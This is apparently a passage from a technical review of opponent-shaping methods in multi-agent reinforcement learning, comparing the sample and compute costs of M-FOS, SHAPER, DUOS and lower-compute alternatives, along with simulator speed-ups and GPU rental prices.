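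If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs in these experiments was one trial, the shaper used only 100,000 to 150,000 environment steps, about a thousandth of M-FOS's total in the Coin Game. The main reason is probably that the opponent was never reset. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes initialising both players at the start of training and testing them as a jointly trained pair, and it doesn't mention resetting the opponent between trials. Without resets, the shaper would have steered one learner through one long training run rather than practising on thousands of new learners.

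This makes the task easier than the one M-FOS and SHAPER face. The researchers trained a separate shaper for each of the opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and shaping succeeded every time. But in these tests they didn't try a finished shaper against a new learner or let the old opponent keep learning after training ended. An opponent earning 0.10 per round in the IPD could guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting. It had probably almost stopped trying defection, and it might have escaped exploitation if something had made it explore again.

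Even a trial of 100 moves caused training problems. The shaper's value predictor must estimate rewards over the whole trial, and at first its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the signal for improving the policy. Some agents learned to give illegal answers because this made their future reward easier to predict. The researchers fixed this by giving the predictor's error much less weight, and they tuned the shaper's learning rate and other settings separately for different games and opponents. The reported training runs do not include the compute used for this tuning.

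### What one opponent update costs

Each opponent update takes far more compute when the opponent is a language model, even if it learns from fewer moves. The table compares an update in ShapeLLM with one in IPD in the Matrix. The figures are based on the assumptions that SHAPER's opponent has a network as large as SHAPER's own and that each training pass takes as much compute as three runs of the network. Gemma has about 2.6 billion parameters, and the opponent's prompt is roughly 100 tokens long.

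| | IPD in the Matrix | ShapeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Moves per update | 50 × 128 = 6,400 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Inputs processed per move | 1 observation | 100 tokens |
| Network runs, play and learning | 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 |
| Operations per run and input | 44,000 | 5.2 billion |
| Operations per update | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

The language model's update takes about 100,000 times as much arithmetic as the grid-world network's. The ratio would be nearer 10,000 if the grid-world network's convolutional layers need ten times the operations assumed here. Training only the adapters saves some computation during learning, but the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour requires an additional run.

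An A100 working at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need about 1.7 seconds per update. 1,500 updates would then take 42 minutes, and the 16,000 opponent updates in M-FOS's Coin Game run would take about seven and a half hours. SHAPER's 500 million updates in IPD in the Matrix would take roughly 230,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 960 it used for the whole run. These estimates leave out the shaper, which would roughly double them if it were the same size and also trained with PPO. Restarting a small language model for every trial is therefore feasible in a run the size of M-FOS's, but would require a great deal of hardware in one the size of SHAPER's.

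Memory is less of an obstacle, because opponents can share the same frozen model and differ only in their adapters. The adapters have about 400,000 parameters here, so resetting an opponent replaces only a very small part of the model. Training the shaper's adapters with evolution strategies would be harder, because with 1,000 candidates and 400,000 parameters, the rule of thumb gives a cosine of only 0.05 between the estimated and true gradients.

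The calculation also assumes that players answer with a single token. If each wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before moving, the amount of computation would rise about elevenfold, and the elapsed time could rise more because a model generates its tokens one after another. Larger models would increase the computation roughly in proportion to the number of parameters they use for each token. The October 2025 version of the ShapeLLM paper covers only the one small model, which the researchers attribute to their limited computing resources, so its results don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to shape. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead used Advantage Alignment to train language models, partly because that method scales better computationally.

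## An independent tournament and the cheaper alternatives

The scores in the earlier sections mostly come from the teams that designed the methods, each using its own games and opponents. In 2026, Lee and colleagues published a tournament in which they retrained M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG and played them against one another under common rules. They had not worked on any of these three methods, but they also entered their own, DUOS, and chose the games, format and scoring. This makes DUOS's first place less convincing than their comparison of the other methods.

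### Games, entrants and checks

The tournament covered the IPD, matching pennies, chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In the four matrix games, a trial had 50 episodes of 20 rounds, and each pair of trained agents played 128 trials. A Coin Game trial had 16 episodes of 16 steps, with 512 games in parallel. In the matrix games, Lee and colleagues trained DUOS, M-FOS and COALA-PG with five random seeds each and SHAPER with three. In the Coin Game, they used three seeds for every trained method. An entrant's score is its average reward per round against the other entrants, not counting games against copies of itself.

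Four entrants needed no outer training: the naive learner, LOLA, POLA and Reciprocator. POLA is a later version of LOLA that limits how far each update moves the policy. Both estimated the opponent's policy from its moves. Reciprocator adds a term to its own reward that depends on the opponent's returns.

Lee and colleagues checked their implementations against the original papers where they could, and wrote down nearly all the pass criteria before running the checks. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 per round in the original IPD, close to the published −1.06. M-FOS passed its checks, SHAPER narrowly failed in the IPD, and the rebuilt COALA-PG reproduced one of two results, so it played only the IPD. Reciprocator failed on all eight seeds with the formula in its paper but passed on all eight with its released code. Two methods that use fewer resources, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, failed their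 checks and did not enter the tournament.

DUOS came first overall with 0.815, on a scale where the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. SHAPER got 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391. The 95% intervals for DUOS and SHAPER meet at 0.78. The ranking also depends on which agents take part. SHAPER was entered in chicken and Stag Hunt only after Lee and colleagues had computed the first scores, which dropped DUOS from first to third in chicken and from fourth to fifth in Stag Hunt. DUOS also had the advantage of having trained against copies of itself and against agents built to exploit it, while the M-FOS and SHAPER entrants had trained only against naive learners.

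### What outer training bought in the matrix games

The table gives the IPD scores, where mutual cooperation earns 3 per round and mutual defection 1. The trial counts come from multiplying the published settings together.

| Entrant | Score | Outer-training trials | Information available during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | about 4.7 million | own payoffs, both players' moves in the last episode |
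| LOLA | 1.96 | none | both players' moves and payoffs; assumes a naive opponent |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 10 million | every move so far in the trial |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 4.2 million | the opponent's exact policy |
| POLA | 1.79 | none | same as LOLA |
| M-FOS without the opponent's policy | 1.73 | 4.2 million | both players' moves in the last episode |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | none | the opponent's exact policy and payoffs, plus practice games |
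| Naive learner | 1.64 | none | the opponent's exact policy |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 384,000 | every move so far in the trial |

LOLA did as well as SHAPER and M-FOS without any outer training. Its 0.02 lead over SHAPER is too small to mean much, but millions of training trials gave the two shapers no visible advantage in this tournament.

M-FOS and SHAPER did outperform LOLA against the naive learner, the opponent they had trained on, earning 3.88 and 3.53 per round compared with LOLA's 2.90. Against the other seven opponents, the order was reversed, with averages of 1.63 for M-FOS, 1.72 for SHAPER and 1.83 for LOLA. The naive learner was one of eight opponents, or 12.5%. On these figures, SHAPER would overtake LOLA overall if naive learners made up more than about 15% of opponents, and M-FOS would do so above about 17%. Whether the outer training is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on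 how many naive learners the shaper will meet.

M-FOS also relied on seeing its opponent's exact policy, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. When Lee and colleagues gave it the moves from the last episode instead, its score fell from 1.91 to 1.73. SHAPER scored 1.94 with only the moves. LOLA did not see the opponent's policy either, but it needed to know the opponent's payoffs.

The untrained methods do more computation during each encounter. POLA may take up to 5,000 optimisation steps for a single update. LOLA uses no practice games, but Reciprocator plays 2,048 of them, each 20 rounds long, before each update, or about 2 million practice rounds in a trial with only 1,000 scored rounds. SHAPER's training took at least 10 billion rounds, which Reciprocator would match after about 5,000 opponents.

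Outer training helped more in matching pennies, where SHAPER came first with 0.12 per round, while LOLA scored −0.08 and the naive learner −0.20. It hurt in chicken, where SHAPER scored 1.35 and M-FOS 1.34, below the naive learner's 1.53. SHAPER and M-FOS had both learned to drive straight because naive learners swerve, so they mostly crashed when they played each other, earning 0.26 and 0.06.

### Coin Game scores and training steps

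The Coin Game allows a more direct comparison of samples, since every method trained on sampled play with the same trial format. SHAPER's settings in the tournament imply

3,000 generations × 4,000 candidates × 512 games × 16 episodes × 16 steps ≈ 1.6 × 10¹² steps

This is about an eighth of the total implied by its original Coin Game settings. The self-play column again runs from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

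| Entrant | Score per step | Self-play | Outer-training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 0.334 | 0.000 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| M-FOS | 0.194 | 0.774 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| DUOS | 0.048 | 1.000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰, plus exploiters |
| Naive learner (PPO) | −0.289 | 0.900 | none |
| Reciprocator | −0.559 | 0.954 | none |

M-FOS scored 0.48 more per step than the naive learner after 131 million training steps. SHAPER used 12,000 times as many steps and scored only 0.14 higher than M-FOS. About half of that difference comes from SHAPER's games against M-FOS. Against the three opponents they had in common, SHAPER averaged 0.43 and M-FOS 0.36. The two methods use different networks and optimisers, and M-FOS receives both players' rewards, so these figures do not show how either would improve with a longer run.

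SHAPER's extra training also did not improve its results against copies of itself. There, it came last in the Coin Game and on average over four games, but first in Stag Hunt, where coordination benefits both players.

DUOS is a clearer case of wasted training. In the Coin Game, its learned rule can only multiply an ordinary learner's update by a number between −1 and 1. After more than 30 billion steps, the multipliers had all settled between 0.99 and 1.00. The learned rule was therefore nearly identical to REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method from 1992, and was not shaping its opponents. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the restricted form of the rule. If they are right, a longer run would not have helped.

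A separate self-play experiment gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS only against itself for 243,200 Coin Game trials, and its average reward was 0.075 per step. M-FOS averaged 0.073 after about 900 self-play trials, although one of its three runs ended with a negative return. In the IPD, however, DUOS reached full cooperation with about an eleventh as many self-play trials as M-FOS.

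### How DUOS learns a reusable rule

In DUOS, the policy starts from random values for each new opponent, and only the update rule carries over.

After each episode in a matrix game, a small network processes each of the five possible states separately. Its inputs are how often the state came up, how often the opponent cooperated there, how likely DUOS was to cooperate, the average reward, and DUOS's own payoffs. It also keeps a running memory of earlier episodes. For each state, it outputs a change of up to 1 in the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of cooperating. An increase of 1 moves a probability of 50% to 73%, and five in a row move it to over 99%. The rule can therefore change a policy drastically within a few episodes, but not in one.

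Against a naive learner in the IPD, both players at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. To test whether DUOS had steered its opponent into cooperating, Lee and colleagues reran the trials with DUOS using its final policy throughout. The naive learner then cooperated in 14% of rounds in the last episode. The sequence of policies had therefore produced the cooperation, as in M-FOS's two-phase strategy. DUOS lost six of its eight IPD pairings but still came first, because the score counts a player's own reward and its narrow losses often came with high rewards for both sides.

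Learning the rule took two stages. In the first, the program ran 800 outer updates against four types of opponent, with 128 trials for each type:

800 × 4 × 128 = 409,600 trials

In the second stage, the program repeatedly trained a new opponent to exploit the current rule, then trained the rule against a mixture that included the exploiters. Six rounds of 200 outer updates added 614,400 trials for the rule. Each exploiter learned by evolution strategies, with 150 updates, 64 random directions and 32 trials for each candidate. If the program tried every direction both forwards and backwards, as this type of evolution strategy normally does, the exploiters used

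6 × 150 × 64 × 2 × 32 ≈ 3.7 million trials

Testing six versions of the rule against the six exploiters took about 18,000 more trials, bringing the total to about 4.7 million trials of 2,000 rounds each, or 9.5 billion rounds. Nearly four-fifths of the trials went into training exploiters. DUOS used about as many samples as the retrained SHAPER and slightly more trials than M-FOS.

The second stage improved the IPD score very little. The first-stage rule scored 2.16 and the final version 2.18, a difference well within the uncertainty. An IPD rule as good as the tournament winner therefore needed only about a tenth as many trials as M-FOS. The exploiters helped more in matching pennies, where they raised DUOS's score from 0.03 to 0.07 and cut what a newly trained exploiter could gain against it from 0.38 to 0.14 per round.

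### When reuse repays the training

In Lee and colleagues' field without SHAPER, the IPD rule scored 1.81 in chicken with no further training, while a rule trained on chicken in the same way scored 2.105. The corresponding scores in Stag Hunt were 3.42 and 3.67.

Reusing the rule saves a training run but gives up some reward in every round played. Let C be the number of rounds needed to train a new rule, g the extra reward per round that it would earn, and r the cost of one training round, measured in points of reward. A new rule is worth training only if the agent will play more than

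n = r × C / g rounds

In chicken, C is about 9.5 billion and g is 0.295, so n is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × r. If one point of reward is worth a million training rounds, the threshold is 32,000 rounds, or 32 opponents at the tournament's 1,000 rounds each. If a point is worth a thousand, the threshold rises to 32,000 opponents, and reusing the old rule is better for anyone who expects to face fewer. Skipping the exploiter stage would lower both thresholds by a factor of about 11, if the first stage alone gave the same gain.

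The specially trained rule has a better average score in chicken, but it gives way to opponents who drive straight. This raised M-FOS's score from 1.60 to 2.31 and left the specially trained rule in third place, whereas the reused rule had come first. A newly trained exploiter could also take 0.89 points per round from the specially trained rule, compared with 0.02 from the reused one.

Reuse in other games does little to offset the original IPD training when the alternative is LOLA, which needs no training. DUOS beat LOLA by 0.22 per round in the IPD and 0.03 in chicken, but lost to it by 0.10 in Stag Hunt. At these margins, DUOS would need about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ × r rounds of the IPD to offset its training. Playing one round of chicken for every round of the IPD would reduce that figure by only 12%, and in Stag Hunt the user would do better to switch to LOLA. Reuse could help more where the opponent's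 payoffs are unknown, since LOLA needs them and DUOS does not. The tournament's matrix games can't show how much more, because they included no untrained method that relied only on its own experience.

### LOQA and Advantage Alignment

LOQA and Advantage Alignment avoid the outer loop by replacing the opponent's learning process with a simple assumption about how it chooses actions. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) assumes that an opponent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return it expects from that action. The shaper's behaviour affects those returns. If it defects whenever the opponent defects, the opponent's return from defecting falls, so under this assumption the opponent will defect less. The shaper can estimate this effect from an ordinary batch of games and add it to its policy gradient, without having to train an opponent from scratch.

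*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* makes the same assumption and also assumes that each opponent is learning to maximise its own return. It reduces the calculation to one extra term. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the player's average. If A¹ is the shaper's advantage and A² the opponent's, the method replaces the shaper's advantage at step t with

A¹ₜ + βγ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) × A²ₜ

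where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket is a record of how well the interaction has gone for the shaper so far. Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now costs the shaper 0.5 but gives the opponent an advantage of 1. If the bracket equals 2, the adjusted advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, so the shaper learns to cooperate. If it equals −2, the result is −2.3, and the shaper learns to retaliate. Computing this requires an estimate of the opponent's returns, but no second derivatives.

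Aghajohari and colleagues report training LOQA in about 15 minutes on one A100 in the IPD, and in two hours in the Coin Game, where POLA took eight hours. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports policies close to tit-for-tat in the IPD, averaged over ten seeds.

Lee and colleagues could not reliably reproduce either result. They reproduced LOQA's published IPD policy on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper and on none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Those failures are limited evidence against Advantage Alignment because its team had not released code for the IPD or printed the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it on LOQA's code and try two sets of payoffs. For LOQA, a one-in-three success rate would be tolerable at 15 minutes per attempt, since a working agent would take about 45 minutes on average. But the failures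 mean that LOQA's low compute requirement has not been independently confirmed.

These methods also need less compute because they do less. LOQA's discount factor in the Coin Game is 0.7, which gives an effective horizon of about three moves. Advantage Alignment's effective horizon in the IPD is about ten rounds, while a SHAPER trial in IPD in the Matrix lasts 64,000 moves. The methods that need less compute also mainly produce agents that reciprocate. Tit-for-tat never earns more than its opponent, so in Lee and colleagues' version of the IPD it cannot average above 3 per round, whereas M-FOS earned 3.88 against a naive learner. For stable cooperation, the lower-compute methods may work just as well, but they do not replace a shaper that plans over hundreds of opponent updates.

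### Investment simulations and hidden-role games

Two applications from 2026 use the methods that need less compute. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits everyone, and investors choose which companies to fund. With the simulator's original settings, even very strong incentives for green investment barely changed the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied the effect of mitigation spending by 70, which turned the game into a social dilemma.

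In that version, Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth and spent much less on mitigation than PPO agents with green incentives. The method can therefore run with eight learning agents and continuous choices. The result provides little evidence about how much compute or how many samples meta-learned shaping needs by comparison, because Advantage Alignment was compared only with versions of PPO. The paper describes M-FOS and LOLA as scaling poorly but does not test either in the simulation.

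*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method for shaping what other players believe in games with secret roles, such as Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage a team of five. D-BOS uses Bayes' rule to estimate how each observer's beliefs change after every action. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is a spy, then sees that player cast a vote that a spy would cast 60% of the time and a loyal player 20% of the time. The observer's estimate rises to 75%. D-BOS differentiates through up to five such updates to find actions that lead to useful beliefs. These derivatives take little computation because a belief over a few roles is much smaller than an opponent's network.

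In Avalon, the spy won 34% of games with PPO and 56% with the best version of D-BOS, over three seeds. In Rescue-the-General, a game with images and a larger map, the win rate rose from 10% with PPO to 21% when D-BOS looked three steps ahead, but fell to 7% with five. The standard error on the 21% is 14 percentage points, so the improvement is uncertain. The decline at five steps is consistent with a bound that Sane and colleagues prove on the gradient error, which includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps. Looking further ahead is therefore a problem here too, although each step is a single move rather than an opponent update.

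Each Rescue-the-General run took 150 million environment steps and about two days. The game itself accounted for most of that time, since PPO without shaping took about as long. Sane and colleagues left out M-FOS and LOLA as computationally intractable, without measuring them. For M-FOS, speed is a better reason than the number of samples, since it used 131 million steps in the Coin Game, slightly fewer than one of these runs. The Rescue-the-General runs averaged about 870 steps per second, and at that rate SHAPER's run in IPD in the Matrix would take more than a century.

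### Learning about the opponent within one game

Another way to avoid the outer loop is to make the opponent's learning much shorter. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained recurrent agents on 100-round IPD games. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a player with five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. Agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to infer this from the moves and adapt within a single game.

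Such an agent behaves like a naive learner, but it finishes learning within one game and without changing its parameters. This makes it vulnerable to shaping. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the random players and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative. In the full mixture, agents learned to cooperate across ten seeds. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random players or revealed the opponent's identity at the start, because agents then didn't need to adapt during play.

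The training budget depends strongly on the algorithm. The main one, predictive policy improvement, trains a model to predict the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. It started from 200,000 games between random players, then collected 20,000 more in each of 30 phases:

(200,000 + 30 × 20,000) × 100 rounds = 80 million rounds

This is about a fifteenth of COALA-PG's total in the IPD and less than a hundredth of what SHAPER used in the tournament version. The reduction in computation is smaller. Weis and colleagues retrained the model from scratch in each phase on all the games collected so far, with ten passes over the data. Training therefore processed roughly 15 billion rounds, using each sampled round about 180 times on average. The agent also simulates 15 rounds ahead when it evaluates a move.

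They also tried advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method with no predictive model. It reached cooperation in the mixed population too, but one of their plots shows that it had not converged after 70,000 updates. At 4,096 games per update, that would be about 29 billion rounds, more than 350 times the total for the predictive method, so a method without an outer loop can still need many samples. A2C was also less stable when two extortionate agents trained against each other, and some of its five seeds fell back into defection.

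All these experiments used the IPD, and the agents influenced each other within a game for at most 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues did not test whether a trained agent could steer a conventional naive learner through hundreds of parameter updates, which is the task that makes M-FOS and SHAPER require so much compute and so many samples.

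## Simulator speed, hardware prices and what they can buy

SHAPER's trials of 500 opponent updates were feasible in the early 2020s largely because of a change in software. In the traditional reinforcement learning setup, the game runs on the central processor (CPU) and the neural networks run on a GPU, so data has to cross between the two at every move. According to *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026), simulation typically takes 50 to 90% of training time.

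JAX lets researchers write a game in Python and run it on the same GPU as the agents' networks. Pax, the library behind SHAPER, relies on three JAX functions. `vmap` turns code for one game into code for thousands of games that advance together, `jit` compiles the code for the GPU, and `lax.scan` runs a whole sequence of moves without returning to Python after each one. According to UCL DARK's README, Pax applies these functions to the agents as well as the game, so the opponent can learn on the same GPU that simulates its games. Evolution strategies add more parallel work, since all the candidates can play at once. SHAPER's run played 50,000 games at a time on eight GPUs.

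In the doctoral thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, which includes the work on both SHAPER and JaxMARL, Willi (2026) presents JaxMARL as a way to relieve computational bottlenecks in this kind of research.

### Measured speed-ups

UCL DARK give no speed-up figure for Pax, but other JAX libraries offer close comparisons. *JaxMARL* includes the Coin Game and STORM, a family of 8 by 8 grid games like the ones SHAPER played. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured games adapted from Melting Pot. Karten and colleagues had AI coding agents rewrite existing simulators, including one for Pokémon battles. The table gives environment steps per second with players moving at random and no learning. Each baseline is a single copy of the original game on a CPU.

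| Game | Source | Original | JAX version | Parallel games | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | *JaxMARL* | 20,000 | 40 million | 10,000 | A100 | 2,000 |
| Coins | Guo and colleagues | 12,000 | 3.4 million | 4,096 | A100 | 280 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Guo and colleagues | 4,500 | 2.7 million | 4,096 | A100 | 600 |
| Pokémon battles | Karten and colleagues | 21,000 | 500 million | about 65,000 | RTX 5090 | 23,000 |

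These gains come from running many games at once. A single Coin Game in JAX runs at only 4,700 steps per second on the GPU, less than a quarter of the original's speed on a CPU. Speed also grows more slowly than the number of games. When Guo and colleagues went from 1,024 to 4,096 parallel games, Coins became only 2.4 times as fast.

The choice of baselines also makes the ratios look larger. JaxMARL's test machine had a 64-core processor, and if every core had run its own Coin Game at full speed, the GPU's advantage would have been about 31-fold instead of 2,000-fold. The Pokémon simulator's baseline was a server designed for people playing online rather than for speed.

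Speed-ups are smaller in actual training because the networks also take time to run. Guo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps of Coins in under three hours on one A100 and 14 CPU cores. On the same hardware, the same number of steps with Melting Pot took around 150 hours using one standard training library and 1,300 using another. The faster Coins run still averaged only about 93,000 steps per second, compared with 3.4 million when the agents moved at random.

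The largest training speedups come from running many experiments in parallel. According to *JaxMARL*, a single PPO run in a simple game with moving particles was 14 times as fast as in existing libraries, while runs trained together on one GPU were up to 12,500 times as fast per run. With a Q-learning method, one run took 130 seconds and 1,024 simultaneous runs took 198 seconds. A lab with spare parallel capacity can therefore repeat and tune small experiments in little extra time, but it gains much less if it needs a single experiment to finish sooner.

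### Software gains already in SHAPER's budget

SHAPER's 960 GPU-hours already include the speedup from JAX, so dividing them by the ratios in the table would count it twice. By a rough estimate, even a simulator that took no time would save only about a tenth of those hours. In a batch of 10,000 STORM games on an A100, each game advances by about 1,500 moves per second. At that rate, the 6,250 games on each of SHAPER's GPUs would produce about 9.4 million steps per second, and the run's 3.2 trillion steps would take about 95 GPU-hours. Most of the remaining time would go to the networks and the opponents' learning. The estimate draws on two different versions of the game, and some of SHAPER's GPUs may have been slower than an A100.

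Karten and colleagues' results also show that software gains have limits. Their agents' version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was 37 times as fast as a standard CPU version but only 4% faster than MJX, Google's optimised GPU simulator. A Game Boy emulator became only 1.5 times as fast in training.

Rewriting a simulator has become very cheap. The agents cost from 5 cents for Pong to an estimated $6 for the Pokémon simulator, whose original has more than 100,000 lines of code. They tested each component, then pairs of components, then whole games against the original. The researchers then trained policies in one version and checked that they scored equally well in the other. A similar process could probably produce a JAX version of Melting Pot's 23 by 15 board for a few dollars. But training compute also limited Khan and colleagues, and a new simulator wouldn't reduce it much.

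### Hardware and rental prices

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that hardware gains add to software gains. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then climbed faster as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the average rate continued, compute would cost a tenth as much in 5.8 years and a thousandth as much in about 17. An older Epoch AI analysis found that performance per dollar across GPUs generally rose tenfold every 8.2 years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 25 years.

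SHAPER would probably benefit less than these trends suggest, because Epoch AI's figures measure peak arithmetic and SHAPER's tiny networks probably used less than a fifth of an A100's peak. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much peak performance per dollar of purchase price as an A100 did in 2023, but a run like SHAPER's could leave much of the extra capacity unused.

The price of renting a GPU also depends on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rental prices for the H100, the A100's successor, had risen by 40%. By November, an H100 cost about $2 to $12 per hour on demand, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article for the GPU rental service Akash. The article cites a market median of about $3.39.

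The large cloud companies charge more. An October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for eight prepaid H100s at $47.76 per hour, or $5.97 each. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's on-demand price for eight at $88.49 per hour, or $11.06 each.

The next table applies three of these rates to SHAPER's run in IPD in the Matrix and to the earlier estimates for repeated runs and tuning.

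| Work | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $3.39 | At $11.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SHAPER run | 960 | $1,900 | $3,300 | $10,600 |
| SHAPER with five seeds | 4,800 | $9,600 | $16,300 | $53,100 |
| SHAPER, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, five seeds each | 14,400 | $28,800 | $48,800 | $159,000 |
| Tuning SHAPER, one setting at a time | 8,500 | $17,000 | $28,800 | $94,000 |
| Tuning SHAPER, every combination | 66,000 | $132,000 | $224,000 | $730,000 |

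These figures are probably somewhat too high, because an H100 is faster than the GPUs used in the original runs. Most research groups could afford a single run at the median price. Five seeds plus the lighter tuning would cost about $45,000, so a new result costs far more than repeating a known one. The tuning rows assume full-length runs.

### What a price fall would add to the horizon

A lab with a fixed budget can spend everything it saves from lower prices on longer trials. If the total cost grows with the k-th power of the horizon and prices fall by a factor of F, the horizon can be F^(1/k) times as long. If each extra round of memory multiplies the cost by 16, as in the R-FOS bound for matching pennies, the same price drop adds only ln F / ln 16 rounds. The table starts from SHAPER's horizon of 500 opponent updates, except in the last row, where the horizon is the number of past rounds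 in a tabular shaper's memory.

| How the total cost grows | Prices fall tenfold | Prices fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the horizon | 5,000 updates (10 times as many) | 500,000 updates (1,000 times) |
| With its square | 1,600 updates (3.2 times) | 16,000 updates (32 times) |
| With its cube | 1,100 updates (2.2 times) | 5,000 updates (10 times) |
| 16-fold per remembered round | 0.8 extra rounds | 2.5 extra rounds |

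Proportional growth assumes that longer trials don't require more outer updates or candidates. This assumption is best supported for small shapers trained with evolution strategies against naive learners, because SHAPER still worked in two games when opponents learned for longer than they had in training. But the longest of those tests lasted 5,000 episodes, far short of 500,000.

When shaping brings a fixed total benefit regardless of trial length, a better guess is that the simulation steps evolution strategies need grow with the square of the horizon. By the earlier variance formulas, the number of trials needed then grows in proportion to the horizon, and so does the length of each trial. The same reasoning gives the cube of the horizon for a basic policy gradient. Both results are inferences, and a good value predictor could reduce the number of steps needed.

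Experiments support the 16-fold growth only for the tabular shaper that Fung and colleagues tested in matching pennies. That shaper needed about a million trials with four remembered actions, so a budget a thousand times as large would be enough for six but not seven. SHAPER's results in much larger games are strong evidence that this growth rate does not apply to its recurrent network.

### Opponent updates that must happen in sequence

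A lab that can afford more GPUs can run more trials at once, but it still has to wait for each opponent to make its updates in order. SHAPER's run in IPD in the Matrix took about five days because 1,000 × 500 × 128 = 64 million moves had to happen in sequence, with 500,000 pauses for opponents to learn. On the same hardware, trials ten times as long would take 50 days, and trials a thousand times as long would take almost 14 years. If GPU-hours were a thousand times cheaper, the 14-year run would cost only about $3,300 but would take just as long.

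Spreading the games over more GPUs would shorten the run, but only by a limited amount. A single STORM game running alone on an A100 advances by about 2,500 moves per second, compared with 1,500 for each game in a batch of 10,000. Even at the higher speed, 64 million moves take seven hours, not counting the time to run the players' networks.

The opponents' learning adds to this. In Khan and colleagues' settings, each opponent update makes two passes over the data, which is split into eight parts, for a total of 16 small gradient steps. The whole run needs eight million of these steps in sequence, which would take another 11 hours at five milliseconds each. On these assumptions, unlimited A100s could cut SHAPER's five days to about 18 hours at best. A horizon a thousand times as long would still take two years.

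Faster individual steps would help, but a GPU may not be the best chip for them, because a single Coin Game ran four times as fast on a CPU as on a GPU. Epoch AI's trend measures total arithmetic per dollar, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a chip can run a long sequence of small steps.

More parallel hardware could also reduce the number of generations, because a larger population may allow fewer, larger outer updates. If ten times as many candidates halved the number of generations, the run would finish in half the time but use five times as many GPU-hours. This would be a sensible trade once chips became cheap enough, but it wouldn't shorten a single trial.

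### Memory and larger opponents

Opponents of SHAPER's size take up little memory. Training with an optimiser such as Adam requires about 12 bytes per parameter, so a thousand opponents with 21,896 parameters each need about 0.26 gigabytes. A thousand opponents with 200 million parameters each would need 2.4 terabytes, the entire memory of 30 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The games can also use a lot of memory. Karten and colleagues' Pokémon simulator used about 28 gigabytes for 65,000 parallel battles.

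PPO also has to store every move of a trial. If each move took 500 bytes, 50 games of 64,000 moves would fill 1.6 gigabytes. A horizon a thousand times as long would require 1.6 terabytes for a single opponent. The program could recompute some of this data when needed, but that would take more arithmetic. Evolution strategies don't need to store the moves.

Larger networks also make fast simulators less useful. In Karten and colleagues' rewritten single-agent games, simulation took at most 4% of training time with a 200-million-parameter model, so speeding it up further would hardly matter. The 2.6-billion-parameter opponents considered earlier would need roughly 230,000 GPU-hours to make as many updates as SHAPER's opponents did. That would cost about $780,000 at the median H100 price, excluding the shaper. A thousandfold price fall would cut this to $780, so hardware prices matter more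 here than for SHAPER's small networks. Large language models also make better use of a GPU's arithmetic capacity, so their costs should follow Epoch AI's trend more closely.

### Opponents that nobody can simulate or reset

M-FOS and SHAPER need an opponent that the program can restart thousands or millions of times, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. If a company's pricing software updated once a day, a trial of 500 updates would last 16 months, and the shaper would get only one attempt. A million such trials in sequence would take more than a million years, whatever the price of computing.

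A shaper's developer could train against simulated stand-ins instead. Cheap coding agents might reproduce the rules of the market, but Karten and colleagues' method needs an original to compare the copy with. They say the method works best when a simulator gives reproducible results, and that network calls or physical hardware may require extra engineering. A rival's learning system is harder to copy, because the developer would usually not know its parameters, data or learning rule, and could not run it privately to check that the copy learns the same way.

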